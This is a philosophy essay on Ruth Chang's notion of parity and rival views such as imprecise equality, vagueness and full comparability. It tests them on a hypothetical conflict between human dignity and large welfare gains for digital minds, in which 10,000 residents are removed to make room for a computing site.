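# Parity between human dignity and digital welfare when welfare gains grow without limit

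## What would it mean for human dignity and digital welfare to be on a par?

Some philosophers believe that two valuable things can be on a par, meaning that they are comparable and neither is better, yet they are not equally good. Ruth Chang proposed this relation, and Derek Parfit and James Griffin had earlier described similar ones. Most of the discussion has concerned careers, works of art and the size of populations, but parity also bears on a newer conflict between human dignity and digital welfare. Computers may one day house digital minds whose lives go well or badly for them, and benefiting these minds may sometimes compromise human dignity. If dignity and digital welfare are on a par, the gain in welfare does not outweigh the loss of dignity. Whether that stays true as the gain becomes enormous depends on what parity is.

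### Better, worse, equal, and possibly something else

When we compare two things, we usually conclude that one is better than the other, worse, or equally good. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, gave the name "Trichotomy Thesis" to the assumption that no other conclusion is possible between comparable things. Part of its appeal is that value then behaves like length, since for any two planks, either one is longer or they are the same length.

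A claim that one option is better than another is also incomplete unless the speaker or the context makes clear in what respect it is better. Chang calls this respect the covering consideration. *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion* gives the example of choosing between saving your own child and saving two strangers. Saving the strangers is exactly twice as good with respect to the number of lives saved. It is much less clear how the options compare with respect to the goodness of saving lives, and there may be no ratio between them.

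For some pairs, none of the three verdicts seems right. Chang's standard example is Mozart and Michelangelo with respect to creativity. Neither seems more creative, and it seems wrong to call them exactly equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good, and incomparable when no positive value relation holds between them. A positive relation, such as "better than", describes how two things stand to each other, while "not worse than" describes only how they don't. Anyone who accepts the Trichotomy Thesis can treat "incommensurable" and "incomparable" as synonyms. If a fourth positive relation holds between some pairs, those pairs are incommensurable but still comparable.

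The vocabulary is unsettled, and Chang herself uses "incommensurable" differently, for things that share no unit of measurement. In her sense, one of two incommensurable things can still be better than the other. For example, a lifetime's achievement contributes far more to a life than a gourmet meal does, though there is no unit for measuring how much more.

Chang argues that the meaning of "comparable" does not rule out a fourth relation beyond better, worse and equally good. She imagines a community on one bank of a river whose members believe in only two relations, better and worse. One of them goes fishing and meets a man from the other bank, who tells him that their two fish are equally good. The first man is baffled, because he thinks that if neither fish is better, they must be incomparable. He has overlooked a relation, and most readers will not think he merely uses the word "incomparable"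 in his own way. People who believe in only three relations might be making the same sort of mistake. Whether they are is a substantive question about value, which a definition can't settle.

### Parity and rough equality

Chang explains parity, the fourth relation, through the difference in value between two things. This difference can have a size, and it can have a direction if it favours one of them. Two things are on a par when the difference has a size but no direction. What a reasonable person may choose also depends on which relation holds.

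| How A and B compare | Does the difference favour one of them? | Size of the difference | What a reasonable person may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | Yes, A | More than zero | Choose A |
| Equally good | No | Zero | Pick either |
| On a par | No | More than zero | Choose either, with sufficient reason for each |
| Incomparable | There is no difference, not even zero | None | Reason gives no answer |

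The last row matters for what follows. In Chang's *Hard Choices*, someone who faces two incomparable options can only "plump" for one of them, which is an arbitrary act outside the exercise of reason. Picking one of two equally good options is arbitrary too, but there reason has reached a conclusion, namely that nothing hangs on the choice. (Joseph Raz, a leading defender of incomparability, disagrees and holds that people can choose rationally between incomparables.)

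Chang argues that a difference in value can have a size but no direction because values have quality as well as quantity. Lemon sorbet and apple pie may both be delicious, one sharp and cold, the other warm and sweet. They differ in tastiness in a way that favours neither, whereas two identical bowls of sorbet don't differ in tastiness at all. On Chang's view, two things are on a par if they differ greatly in quality with respect to the covering consideration but are still in the same neighbourhood of value overall. A thimbleful of sorbet and a generous slice of pie fail the second condition, so the pie is better. Chang concedes that neither condition is precise.

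Unlike equality, parity is neither reflexive nor transitive. Nothing is on a par with itself, because a thing and itself are equally good. It is also possible for A to be on a par with B, and B with C, while C is better than A.

The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz defines a similar relation in terms of preferences. On his account, as Qizilbash presents it in *On Parity and the Intuition of Neutrality*, one thing is better than another when we are rationally required to prefer it, and two things are on a par when we are rationally permitted to prefer either one.

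Parfit described something very close to parity before Chang did. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines a novelist and two poets as candidates for a literary prize. Neither the Novelist nor the First Poet is worse than the other, but they can still be compared, since many poets would be worse candidates than this novelist. In Parfit's phrase, the two are "in the same league". The Second Poet is slightly better than the First but not better than the Novelist, which would be impossible if the Novelist and the First Poet were exactly equal. The small-improvement argument, the main argument for parity, has this form. Parfit then called this "rough comparability", and Griffin, in a 1986 book on well-being, wrote of things that are roughly equal. "Roughly" here does not mean that the difference is small or that the choice is unimportant.

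Parfit later preferred the word "imprecise". Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, defines two things as imprecisely equally good if neither is better, but some third thing could be better or worse than one of them without being better or worse than the other. Careers as a doctor and as a fairly successful writer might be imprecisely equally good. A slightly more successful writing career would be better than the fairly successful one but not better than the medical one. Parfit denies that the imprecision comes from vague concepts, and he thinks it would remain even if we knew all the facts.

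Chang once hoped that parity and imprecise equality were more or less the same idea, but came to think they are not. The standard view, as she describes it, holds that there are only three basic relations, and that whenever a difference in value has a size, some scale of units can measure it. Parfit rejects the second claim but, as Chang reads him, keeps the three relations and allows each a precise and an imprecise version. Accepting parity means rejecting both claims.

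Chang then argues that Parfit needs a fourth relation. Although "imprecisely better" is a kind of better, "imprecisely equal" is not a kind of equal, because it lacks two features of equality. If A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C, and everything is equal to itself. Parfit says outright that imprecise equality lacks the first feature, and it presumably lacks the second. Chang suggests calling this fourth relation parity. Her argument seems hard to resist, but her reading of Parfit as a believer in three relations is less well supported. She admits that the evidence for it is mostly circumstantial, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats his notion as too elusive for a firm verdict on how it differs from hers.

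### The land case

Moral philosophers commonly use "dignity" to mean a status that calls for respect. A person's dignity does not vary from day to day or depend on her usefulness. Others respect it when they treat her say over her own life as something they may not simply override, and a "loss of dignity" is shorthand for an act that overrides it. Much of this usage draws on Kant's contrast between what has a price and what has dignity. Chang's *Hard Choices* describes a related idea. Many philosophers deny that all goods share a unit because they think goods such as human life and loving relationships have a special status and do not belong on the same scale as pleasure or economic efficiency.

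Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. The reference entry *Griffin, James Patrick (1933- )* describes a theory of well-being as an analysis of what it is for a life to go well from the point of view of "the entity living it", which does not confine welfare to human beings. People disagree about what a machine would need to have welfare. One view collected in *Futures with Digital Minds*, a survey of experts by Caviola and Saad (2025), is that subjective experience is unnecessary and something like real goals or desires is enough.

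Welfare and dignity are distinct, since overriding a person's wishes can leave her better off while failing to respect her dignity. The International Panel on Social Progress, a body of academics, also separates them. Its *Social Progress... A Compass* treats equal dignity as a consideration that cuts across all the others, and well-being as one of the basic values.

Suppose that 10,000 people live on a stretch of land. In option H they keep their homes. In option W a government removes them by force to make room for a computing site, and digital minds gain *w* good years of life. One good year is one unit of welfare, and *w* might be 100,000 or ten billion. Suppose also that each of these years counts, so that W with more years is better than W with fewer. Some philosophers will reject this assumption if the site brings new minds into being, because they think that adding beings with good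 lives makes the world neither better nor worse. Qizilbash discusses this intuition at length in connection with human populations.

The residents lose welfare as well as their homes. If removal deprives each of them of five good years on average, their combined loss is 50,000 years, and W is better with respect to total welfare when *w* exceeds 50,000. H is better with respect to dignity whatever the value of *w*, because good years for the minds do not make the removal more respectful. Someone deciding between H and W cares about both welfare and dignity. The covering consideration for that decision is overall moral value, and it is not obvious how the two options compare in that respect.

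The position to be tested is that H and W are on a par in overall moral value, and that W is therefore not better than H. If two options are on a par, then by definition neither is better, so any doubts must concern the premise that H and W are on a par. That premise is not plausible for every value of *w*, because H would plainly be better if the removals produced only a single good year. The position becomes attractive once the gain is large enough to make the comparison hard.

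Parity is attractive partly because it claims less than a more familiar defence of dignity, on which dignity outweighs any gain in welfare. Griffin called this relation "trumping", where any amount of one value, however small, is worth more than any amount of the other. If dignity trumps welfare, then forcing one household out of its home is worse than forgoing a billion good years. Many people who care about dignity will not want to say that, and parity does not commit them to it.

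To call H and W on a par is also to claim more than that they are incomparable. If they were incomparable, and Chang is right about choices between incomparables, a government choosing between the homes and the computing site could only plump for one, without reasons to guide its choice. On the parity view, it can compare the two, find that neither is better, and have sufficient reason to keep the residents where they are. Nobody could then object that it had passed up the better outcome. Defenders of dignity may not at first notice that H is not better than W either, so parity does not forbid the removals. As far as the comparison goes, a government that removed the residents would have sufficient reason too.

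Digital minds are a particular challenge for this kind of position because their total welfare could become very large. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) cites a survey question in which Caviola and Saad asked experts how many years after the first digital mind the combined welfare capacity of all such minds would match that of a thousand, a million, a billion and a trillion humans. Some of these minds might also be super-beneficiaries, beings that turn resources into well-being with superhuman efficiency. On at least one account of parity, the version of rough equality that Qizilbash sets out, a slight improvement to one of two things on a par need not make it the better one, but any significant improvement will. So as *w* grows, a parity that holds at 100,000 good years may no longer hold at ten billion.

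## What does the small-improvement argument show?

The main reason to believe that two options can be neither better, worse nor equally good is a short argument about what happens when one of them gets slightly better. Call the options A and B, and let A+ be a slightly improved version of A. The small-improvement argument has three premises:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
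3. A+ is not better than B.

It follows that A and B are not equally good. Since neither is better, they are incommensurable.

The proof uses the fact that if A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. Two things are equally good when each is at least as good as the other, and X is better than Y when X is at least as good as Y but Y is not at least as good as X. "At least as good as" is also transitive, which means that when X stands in this relation to Y, and Y stands in it to Z, X stands in it to Z too. Now suppose that A and B are equally good and that C is better than A. C is at least as good as A, and A is at least as good as B, so C is at least as good as B. If B were also at least as good as C, then A would be at least as good as C, which contradicts C being better than A. So C is better than B.

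- A+ is at least as good as A, and A is at least as good as B, so A+ is at least as good as B.
- If B were also at least as good as A+, then A, which is at least as good as B, would be at least as good as A+. That is impossible, because A+ is better than A. So B is not at least as good as A+.

A+ is therefore better than B, which contradicts the premise that it isn't. This proof is valid for an improvement of any size. The size matters only because a small improvement makes it easy to believe that A+ is not better than B.

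### Careers, poets and homes

In Raz's example, a person could become a lawyer or a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. In Chang's version, the clarinettist's salary then rises by ten dollars. The raise improves the music career, but it is hard to believe that it makes that career better than the legal one. If the two careers had been exactly equal, ten dollars would have been enough. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, reject the argument but explain well why such cases are easy to construct. The two original options, A and B, have to differ in several respects, so that calling either one better seems tendentious. The improved option, A+, differs only slightly from A, so whatever made it hard to rank A above B also makes it hard to rank A+ above B.

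Parfit's literary prize has the same structure, with the First Poet as A, the Second Poet as A+ and the Novelist as B. A judge who cannot rank the Novelist against the First Poet will also be unable to rank the Novelist against the Second Poet, who is slightly better than the First.

In the land case, let A be W, the computing site, and let B be H, the homes. Suppose that *w* is one million and that neither option is better. A 1% increase adds 10,000 good years, which makes W better than it was, since each year counts. But someone who could not rank the homes against 1,000,000 good years is unlikely to judge 1,010,000 better than the homes. If the improved W is not better than H, then H and W were not equally good. Exact equality would be strange anyway, because one extra good year would then make the removals the better outcome.

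The argument starts from the claim that neither option is better when *w* is a million, but gives no reason to accept it. The claim will be rejected by anyone who looks only at total welfare, since they think W is better, and by anyone who thinks dignity takes priority over welfare, since they think H is better. A 1% increase also isn't always small. When *w* is ten billion, it comes to 100 million good years, 2,000 times what the residents lose. Perhaps W is still no better than H after such an increase, but we can't defend that judgement by comparing the increase to a ten-dollar raise.

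The argument began as a point about preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he attributed to Howard Raiffa, but Dorr and colleagues credit the first version to Ronald de Sousa in 1974. De Sousa aimed it at the completeness axiom of expected utility theory, which requires a rational person, given any two options, to prefer one or be indifferent between them. Johan Gustafsson and Nicolas Espinoza later objected that the main premises of this preference version conflict, though *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued* (2011) avoids the conflict by modifying one of them.

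Parfit, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Raz applied the argument to value in the mid-1980s. Raz turned it into a test, which Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, treat as the origin of the contemporary notion. Two options pass if neither is better than the other and there could be a third option that is better than only one of them. Raz took this to show that the options are incomparable. Chang gave the argument its present name in 2002 and used it to support parity, with a separate "chaining argument" to show that the options are still comparable.

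### Do we just not know which is better?

Perhaps one career is better than the other, or they are exactly equal, and we can't tell which. The clarinettist's raise might then make the music career better than the legal one without our noticing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this reading to Forrester. Donald Regan also defends full comparability, but Dorr and colleagues report that he argues from the requirements of practical reason, and only for the sense of "good" that the philosopher G. E. Moore had in mind.

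Flanigan and Halstead (2018), in *The Small Improvement Argument, Epistemicism, and Incomparability*, connect the ignorance reading with epistemicism, the view that even a vague word has a sharp boundary, which nobody can locate. They ask whether St Paul's Cathedral or the Eiffel Tower is more impressive. If epistemicists are right about "more impressive", one building may be more impressive than the other although we could never tell by looking.

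The usual reply is that more knowledge would not help. Andersson and Herlitz point out that no one can learn whether music is a higher art than sculpture by studying the alternatives or consulting experts. In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, Chang describes her case for parity as an argument by elimination, and ignorance is one of the rival explanations she has to eliminate. The land case supports her, because we have stipulated how many people lose their homes and how many good years the minds gain, so we can only be ignorant of how the gain weighs against the loss.

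Someone who favours the ignorance reading can answer that we don't know this. But then there must be a single correct exchange rate, with an amount of welfare that balances the removals down to the last good year. Many people find that hard to believe. Dorr and colleagues reply that it is no harder to believe than the idea that a single cent can make the difference between a good career and one that isn't good.

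### Could it be vague which is better?

Some men are borderline cases of baldness, and counting their hairs would not settle whether they are bald. "Better than" may have borderline cases too. Constantinescu (2011), in *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy*, contrasts this view, which John Broome defends, with Raz's. For Raz, it is false that the clarinettist's career is better than the lawyer's, worse than it, or equally good. On the vagueness view, one of these three relations holds, but it is indeterminate which. Gustafsson, among others, argues that the small-improvement argument fails for this reason. The argument needs it to be true that neither career is better and that the raise does not make the music career better than the legal one, but both premises may be indeterminate.

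Broome went further and argued that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability. His main premise is the collapsing principle: if it is false that B is better than A, and not false that A is better than B, then A is better than B.

In the land case, H is better when *w* is small. Suppose that as *w* rises, H and W become incommensurable, and that W is better once *w* is large enough. The upper edge of the incommensurable range is presumably vague, so for some values of *w* it is indeterminate whether W is better than H. At those values it is false that H is better and not false that W is better. The collapsing principle then implies that W is better, which contradicts the indeterminacy. The upper edge would therefore have to be sharp to within a single good year, which is implausible. If W never becomes better than H, there is no upper edge, but the same problem arises at the lower edge,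 where H stops being better. Broome concluded that because betterness is plainly vague, no options are incommensurable.

The collapsing principle has turned out to be the weak point. Dorr and colleagues, who share Broome's opposition to incommensurability, refute it with an example. Suppose a statue consists of 100 kilograms of bronze, and a sculptor is halfway through soldering on a 2-kilogram crown, so that it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue yet. It is false that the original bronze is heavier than the statue, and not false that the statue is heavier than the original bronze, so the principle implies that the statue weighs more than 100 kilograms. It is also false that the statue is heavier than the bronze and crown together, and not false that it is lighter, so the principle implies that the statue weighs less than 102 kilograms. But the statue must weigh either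 100 or 102 kilograms, because either the whole crown is part of it or none of it is.

Carlson (2004), in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, had already called the collapsing principle dubious. Elson (2014), in *Borderline cases and the collapsing principle*, argues that it produces a contradiction whenever there is a borderline case and otherwise applies to nothing. Others have tried to repair it, but Dorr and colleagues find the repaired versions less plausible than what Broome wanted to prove.

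In *Parity and Pareto*, Hedden (2024) claims that Broome's argument, which he regards as the most influential against parity, begs the question by relying on the wrong version of Strong Pareto. Strong Pareto is the principle that one thing is better overall if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. Many writers replace "at least as good" with "not worse". The two versions are equivalent if there is no parity, but if there is, the "not worse" version is stronger, and Hedden calls it Super-Strong Pareto.

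Hedden and Muñoz (2023) show in *Dimensions of value* that Super-Strong Pareto has an unacceptable consequence. Suppose that a life as a professor and a life as a journalist are incommensurable, and that a slight improvement to either one does not change this. Three plans give three people the following lives, where "Professor+" is the slightly better life as a professor.

| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 |
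|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Journalist | Professor+ | Professor |
| Ben | Professor | Journalist | Professor+ |
| Cara | Professor+ | Professor | Journalist |

Plan 1 is better than Plan 2 for Cara and not worse for Ann or Ben, so by Super-Strong Pareto it is better overall. Likewise, Plan 2 is better than Plan 3 because of Ann, and Plan 3 is better than Plan 1 because of Ben, so the plans form a cycle in which each is better than the next. Hedden adds that accepting Super-Strong Pareto amounts to denying that options can be insensitive to "mild sweetening", where a slight improvement does not break the deadlock. Someone who uses Super-Strong Pareto against parity has therefore assumed that the small-improvement argument goes wrong. If Hedden is right, Broome's argument fails, but vagueness could still be the correct explanation of hard comparisons.

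Broome still defends the vagueness diagnosis. In *Incommensurateness is vagueness*, he offers two arguments for it but calls neither conclusive. He points out that sometimes neither of two colours seems redder, yet they don't seem equally red. In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Elson argues that vagueness explains most of what is puzzling about incommensurability without the collapsing principle. If so, there is little need for a fourth value relation, since everyone already believes in vagueness.

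Chang's best reply is that hard comparisons differ from borderline cases. If a man is borderline bald, we are as willing to call him bald as not, and we may settle the matter by choosing how to use the word. Two people who choose differently have no substantive disagreement. But people who disagree about whether to remove the residents do not seem to be choosing between two uses of "better".

Dorr and colleagues answer with a ladder of careers that alternates between clarinettist and lawyer, with the pay rising slightly at each step. Someone who finds every pair of neighbouring careers incommensurable will also be reluctant to say of any pair that one is good and the other is not. But if no two neighbours differ in that way and the top career is good, then so is the bottom one, however badly paid. Vague words typically give rise to such puzzles, and the judgement that neighbouring careers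 don't differ in being good feels much like the judgement that neither is better. Dorr and colleagues suspect that people who call neither career better often mean only that neither is definitely better.

These considerations make the vagueness view a serious rival, but they don't show that every hard comparison is vague. In *Incommensurability and vagueness*, Rabinowicz (2009) doubts that we have to choose between vagueness and incommensurability, and describes a formal model that allows both vague value relations and incommensurable options. If the land case is merely vague, a defender of dignity can no longer claim that W is not better than H, only that W is not definitely better.

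### Does "better" leave room for gaps?

The most ambitious objection comes from Dorr and colleagues, who argue that the logic of comparative words rules out incommensurability. They defend a principle they call Comparability, which says that if each of two things is at least as good as itself, then one of them is at least as good as the other. The condition excludes nonsensical comparisons, such as whether the number five is at least as blue as the sky. They think the principle holds for every comparative, including "funnier" and "healthier". Two things on a par would violate Comparability, even though Chang counts them as comparable.

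Part of their evidence against parity is that people infer without hesitation that if Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, then Kyle's is better. If the two papers could be on a par, this inference would be a mistake, because papers on a par are neither as good as each other nor better than each other. Not all relations support this kind of inference. My carburettor is not part of your computer, but nobody infers that your computer is part of my carburettor.

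Another inference poses a bigger problem for the small-improvement argument. If Kara is healthy and Sam is not, then Kara is healthier than Sam. Likewise, a good career is better than one that is not good. Suppose two clarinettists' careers differ only by ten dollars in pay, and the higher-paid one is just good enough to count as good while the other falls just short. A good legal career is better than the lower-paid music career, and a legal career that is not good is worse than the higher-paid one. No legal career can therefore be incommensurable with both. So the small-improvement argument must fail at the boundary of "good", although ten dollars seems no more important there than anywhere else. It fails in the same way at the boundaries of "very good" and "extremely good".

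One response is that these inferences are reliable for most pairs but fail for a few hard ones. Dorr and colleagues object that many generalisations hold in most cases without seeming logically valid, so their opponents still have to explain why these inferences seem valid. This is hard to do, and no defender of parity has clearly done it.

Dorr and colleagues also suspect that the small-improvement argument proves too much. If the chair of a hiring committee says that two candidates have equally good CVs, it would be pedantic to object that teaching one more class would have made either CV better than the other. They suggest that our standard of precision shifts during the argument. We ignore ten dollars when comparing a clarinettist with a lawyer, but count it when comparing two otherwise identical clarinettists. There may be no single standard on which all three premises are true. This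 explanation suits careers better than the land case when *w* is ten billion, because few people would ignore 100 million good years.

A more promising defence of parity relies on Rabinowicz's definition, which appeals to the preferences that reason permits. Dorr and colleagues grant that in some cases reason seems not to require us to prefer either option or to be indifferent between them, but they deny that "better" means "what we are required to prefer". So even if one of H and W must be better in the ordinary sense of the word, it could still be permissible to prefer either. That would preserve much of parity's practical point, but a defender of dignity could no longer infer from the permissibility of preferring H that W is not better.

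Newer arguments for incommensurability have different starting points. *Pareto for the People* (Lederman 2025) presents one, developed with Jeremy Goodman, that starts from an interpretation of the idea that moral betterness is impartial. It concludes that some possible situations cannot be ranked against each other, even as equally good. Its assumptions are consistent with a complete ranking of how well individual people fare. If the argument succeeds, the gaps are in the moral comparison of whole situations, which is the kind of comparison that H and W call for.

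### Small and large improvements

Even if the argument survives these objections, and H and W are incommensurable when *w* is one million, very little follows about the case where *w* is ten billion. The supporting judgement was only that 1% more welfare does not make W better than H. The proof would also work with an enormous improvement, but it would then need the premise that W is not better than H even after that improvement. The example of the ten-dollar raise does not support that premise. *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* explores "huge-improvement" versions of the argument, and any such version needs its own reason to accept the premise.

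Repeating the small step does not supply that reason. Raising *w* from 100,000 to ten billion takes about 1,160 successive increases of 1%. At each step, the latest 1% seems too small to make W better than H. If that were right every time, and W was not better at the start, it would not be better at the end. But by the same reasoning, no salary, however large, could make the clarinettist's career better than the lawyer's. Dorr and colleagues note how closely these step-by-step judgements resemble the small-improvement intuition, and take the resemblance as a sign that the intuition comes from vagueness. Even someone who rejects that diagnosis has to admit that at least one of the step-by-step judgements about salaries is false.

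## Why does parity usually end when the improvement is large?

When two options are hard to rank, making one of them much worse usually makes the ranking easy. Chang relies on this when she argues that options on a par are comparable. The small-improvement argument can't show that they are comparable, since Raz accepts it and concludes that they are incomparable. Chang therefore starts from easy comparisons.

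### Poor examples and outstanding ones

In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a 1997 collection, Chang calls something a "notable" bearer of a value if it is an exceptionally fine example of that value, and a "nominal" bearer if it is an exceptionally poor one. Mozart and Michelangelo are notable bearers of creativity. Talentlessi, a bad artist Chang invents, is a nominal bearer, and Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi.

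Chang uses Talentlessi to argue against a popular explanation of hard comparisons, according to which Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable because music and sculpture involve different kinds of creativity. Talentlessi has the same kinds of creative quality as Michelangelo, but to a pitiful degree. If a difference in kind were enough for incomparability, he would be incomparable with Mozart too. She gives a similar reply to the idea that two options are incomparable whenever each is better in some respect. Commuting by train spares you the traffic, but driving is clearly more relaxing if the tracks are rickety and nobody knows when the train will arrive.

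In the land case, H is clearly better than W when *w* is 1, so the difference in kind between dignity and welfare does not by itself make H and W incomparable.

### The chaining argument

Chang extends the easy comparison to the hard one by a series of slight changes. Her chaining argument has four premises:

1. Mozart is neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo, and they are not equally creative.
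2. Mozart is more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable.
3. A chain of possible sculptors leads from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, each slightly better than the last in one respect and otherwise the same.
4. If two very different things are comparable, a slight change to one of them in a single respect cannot make them incomparable.

The fourth premise, which Chang calls the Small Unidimensional Difference Principle, implies that Mozart is comparable with the second sculptor in the chain, then with the third, and eventually with Michelangelo. The first premise rules out all three usual relations between Mozart and Michelangelo, so a fourth must hold, which Chang calls parity.

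She limits the difference principle to comparisons in which we balance one respect against another. Some economists have thought that we can't compare one person's well-being with another's. On their view, one outcome is better than another only if someone is better off in it and nobody is worse off. Suppose you have 10 units of well-being and I have 9 in one outcome, while you have 9 and I have 10 in another. These outcomes are incomparable, but if your 9 rises to 10, the second becomes better than the first. Here a small change in one respect makes the outcomes comparable, because the comparison depends on a fixed rule and not on balancing respects.

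Suppose we apply the chaining argument to H and W, starting from a single good year and adding one year at a time. If the argument works, H and W are comparable at every value of *w*, including ten billion. But W might still never become better than H, because options on a par are also comparable. The argument needs an obvious ranking at only one end of the chain, and H is obviously better when W is nearly worthless.

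### From worsening to improving

It is less clear that a large improvement also makes the ranking obvious. If we make Michelangelo much worse, he becomes a poor example of creativity while Mozart remains an outstanding one. If we improve him instead, both artists are outstanding. The land case has the same asymmetry. As *w* rises, W becomes an outstanding example of welfare, but H still lets 10,000 people keep their homes. Comparisons like the one between Mozart and Talentlessi therefore support the claim that H is better when *w* is tiny, but not the claim that W is better when *w* is huge.

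When improving one option does not settle the ranking, Chang suggests building a chain by also worsening the other until the ranking is obvious, then restoring the worsened option step by step. Suppose W offers ten billion good years and takes the home of only one resident. Many people would judge W better. We then add the other residents back one at a time until all 10,000 lose their homes. If the difference principle is true, the two options remain comparable throughout, but W may stop being better along the way because the principle preserves only comparability.

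Elsewhere, in a more abstract version of the small-improvement argument, Chang does assume that adding enough to a career's salary makes it better than a very different career, and that subtracting enough makes it worse. She finds it implausible that a single dollar could take the first career from worse to better, so at some salary in between it is neither. The two careers can't be equally good at that salary, because then fifty cents more would make the first career better and fifty cents less would make it worse, and those two salaries are only a dollar apart.

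Chang denies that a single dollar can take a career from worse to better, but her view allows a dollar to take it from on a par to better. Anyone who accepts parity can therefore reject the premise that a slight improvement never makes an option better than the alternative. That premise led to the absurd conclusion that no salary could make the clarinettist's career better than the lawyer's.

In a footnote, Chang considers the suggestion that some kinds of value are so far apart that no amount of small improvements could make an item of one kind better than an item of the other. She replies that such cases are hard to find, because a superb version of one thing is better than a pitiful version of the other. This answers the view that nothing of the first kind is ever better than anything of the second. But defenders of dignity may think that no amount of the first kind is better than H, an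 example of the second that is already very good, and her reply does not answer that view.

The assumption is most plausible for careers. A high enough salary can buy much of what the clarinettist's career lacks, such as security and free time. Chang adds that a large raise may introduce a new value. If a lawyer's salary rises from $82,000 to $515,600, which she gives as the average income of the richest 1% of US households, the lawyer also joins the upper class, and the legal career may then be better than one in hang gliding. Neither explanation obviously applies when more good years for digital minds are weighed against removing people from their homes.

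### Objections to the chaining argument

Boot (2008) argues in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice* that slight changes can add up to a change that matters for comparability. He scores three careers for salary and working environment.

| | Salary | Working environment |
|---|---|---|
| Career A | 10 | 5 |
| Career B | 5 | 10 |
| Career C | 1 | 5 |

Career C is worse than B in both respects, so we can rank them without asking how much salary makes up for a less pleasant workplace. Once C's salary rises past 5 on its way to A's, comparing C with B requires that trade-off. People who believe in incomparability deny that the trade-off is possible, so the easy ranking of B and C gives them no reason to change their minds about A and B.

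In the land case, the trade-off begins above 50,000 good years, where W overtakes H in total welfare. At 50,001, W's advantage is one year, which we can ignore. Boot's second objection is that ignoring a trivial advantage is different from weighing it. Someone can consistently say that 50,001 good years don't justify the removals and that a million good years are incomparable with them.

In the last objection, Boot allows that B may be so much better than C that choosing C would be irrational, even though C's salary is somewhat higher. But choosing either A or B is rationally permissible, and writers such as Raz treat that as a sign that A and B are incomparable. Boot argues that Chang cannot use the difference principle against these writers without assuming that they are wrong.

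*Heaps and Chains* (Elson 2014) presents a dilemma for the chaining argument, because the phrase "comparable with Mozart" is either vague or precise. If it is vague, the argument resembles the fallacy that someone with a million pounds is not rich, because someone with £1 is not rich and one more pound never makes a person rich. If it is precise, and some sculptors are incomparable with Mozart, then one slight improvement in the chain must take us from a comparable sculptor to an incomparable one. The difference principle already rules this out, so the chain adds nothing to it.

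Chang foresaw the worry about vagueness and argued that Mozart and Michelangelo are not a borderline case. Elson replies that her opponents can accept this. They can hold that Talentlessi is definitely worse than Mozart, that Michelangelo is definitely incomparable with Mozart, and that only some sculptors in between are borderline. In the same way, there are borderline cases of being rich, but a millionaire isn't one. Elson adds that he has not shown that parity doesn't exist.

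In *Parity and Comparability* (2016), Andersson suggests that the difference principle begs the question and leaves very little room for incomparability. A series of slight changes can turn almost anything into a hopeless version of itself, so a principle that preserves comparability through such a series would make nearly everything comparable. Chang would welcome that result, since she believes that no options are incomparable, but she can't assume it when arguing with people who believe that some are.

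These objections seriously weaken the chaining argument, but they don't threaten the easy rankings it starts from. Boot explains why someone who believes in incomparability can accept those rankings. When one option's advantage is highly significant and the other's is much less so, the smaller advantage may matter little compared with the larger. He cites Raz, who makes a similar point, and an illustration by Regan, in which a highly successful life of one kind may be better than a modestly successful life of another, even if modestly successful lives of the two kinds are incomparable. Incomparability, like parity, can therefore end when one side becomes good enough, and whether W ever becomes better than H does not depend on which of the two relations holds before that.

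### Does the definition of parity guarantee an end?

If parity could by definition hold only between options that a large enough improvement would make rankable, no further argument would be necessary. Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, proposes a definition precise enough to check. It has two steps:

- One thing is *almost better* than another if it is not better, but either everything better than the first is also better than the second, or everything worse than the second is also worse than the first. The second thing is then *almost worse* than the first.
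- Two things are on a par if neither is better and there is some third thing that is either better than one of them and almost better than the other, or worse than one of them and almost worse than the other.

The third thing can be on either side. Suppose that H is better than W when *w* is below 100,000, and that neither is better when *w* is 100,000 or more. For simplicity, consider only H and the versions of W. Let the third thing be W with exactly 100,000 good years. This is worse than W with a million good years, because it has fewer good years. It is also almost worse than H, because H is not better than it but is better than every version of W with fewer years. So H and W with a million good years are on a par by Carlson's definition, although no version of W is better than H.

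In arguing for his definition of parity, Carlson assumes that if two things are on a par, then some item is either better than everything that is better than only one of them, or worse than everything that is worse than only one of them. He defends this premise with Chang's idea that things on a par are somewhat similar in value, and infers that anything much better than one of them must also be better than the other. If W with ten billion good years is much better than W with one million, then W with ten billion is better than H. Someone who thinks that parity never ends can accept Carlson's definition but must either reject his inference or deny that additional good years ever make W *much* better overall.

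### Modelling the preferences that reason permits

Formal models of parity show more exactly when it ends. *Value Relations* (Rabinowicz 2008) describes and criticises one by the philosopher Joshua Gert. Gert assumes that the strength of a preference can be measured and that it can often be reasonable to favour an option with any strength within a range. If the range for one option runs from 10 to 40 and the range for another runs from 5 to 30, we can reasonably prefer either one. The first option is better only if its whole range lies above the other's, as it would if the second range ran from 5 to 9.

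Parity also ends on this model, unless the range for H has no top. If that range runs from 10 to 40, W becomes better than H once the bottom of W's range rises above 40.

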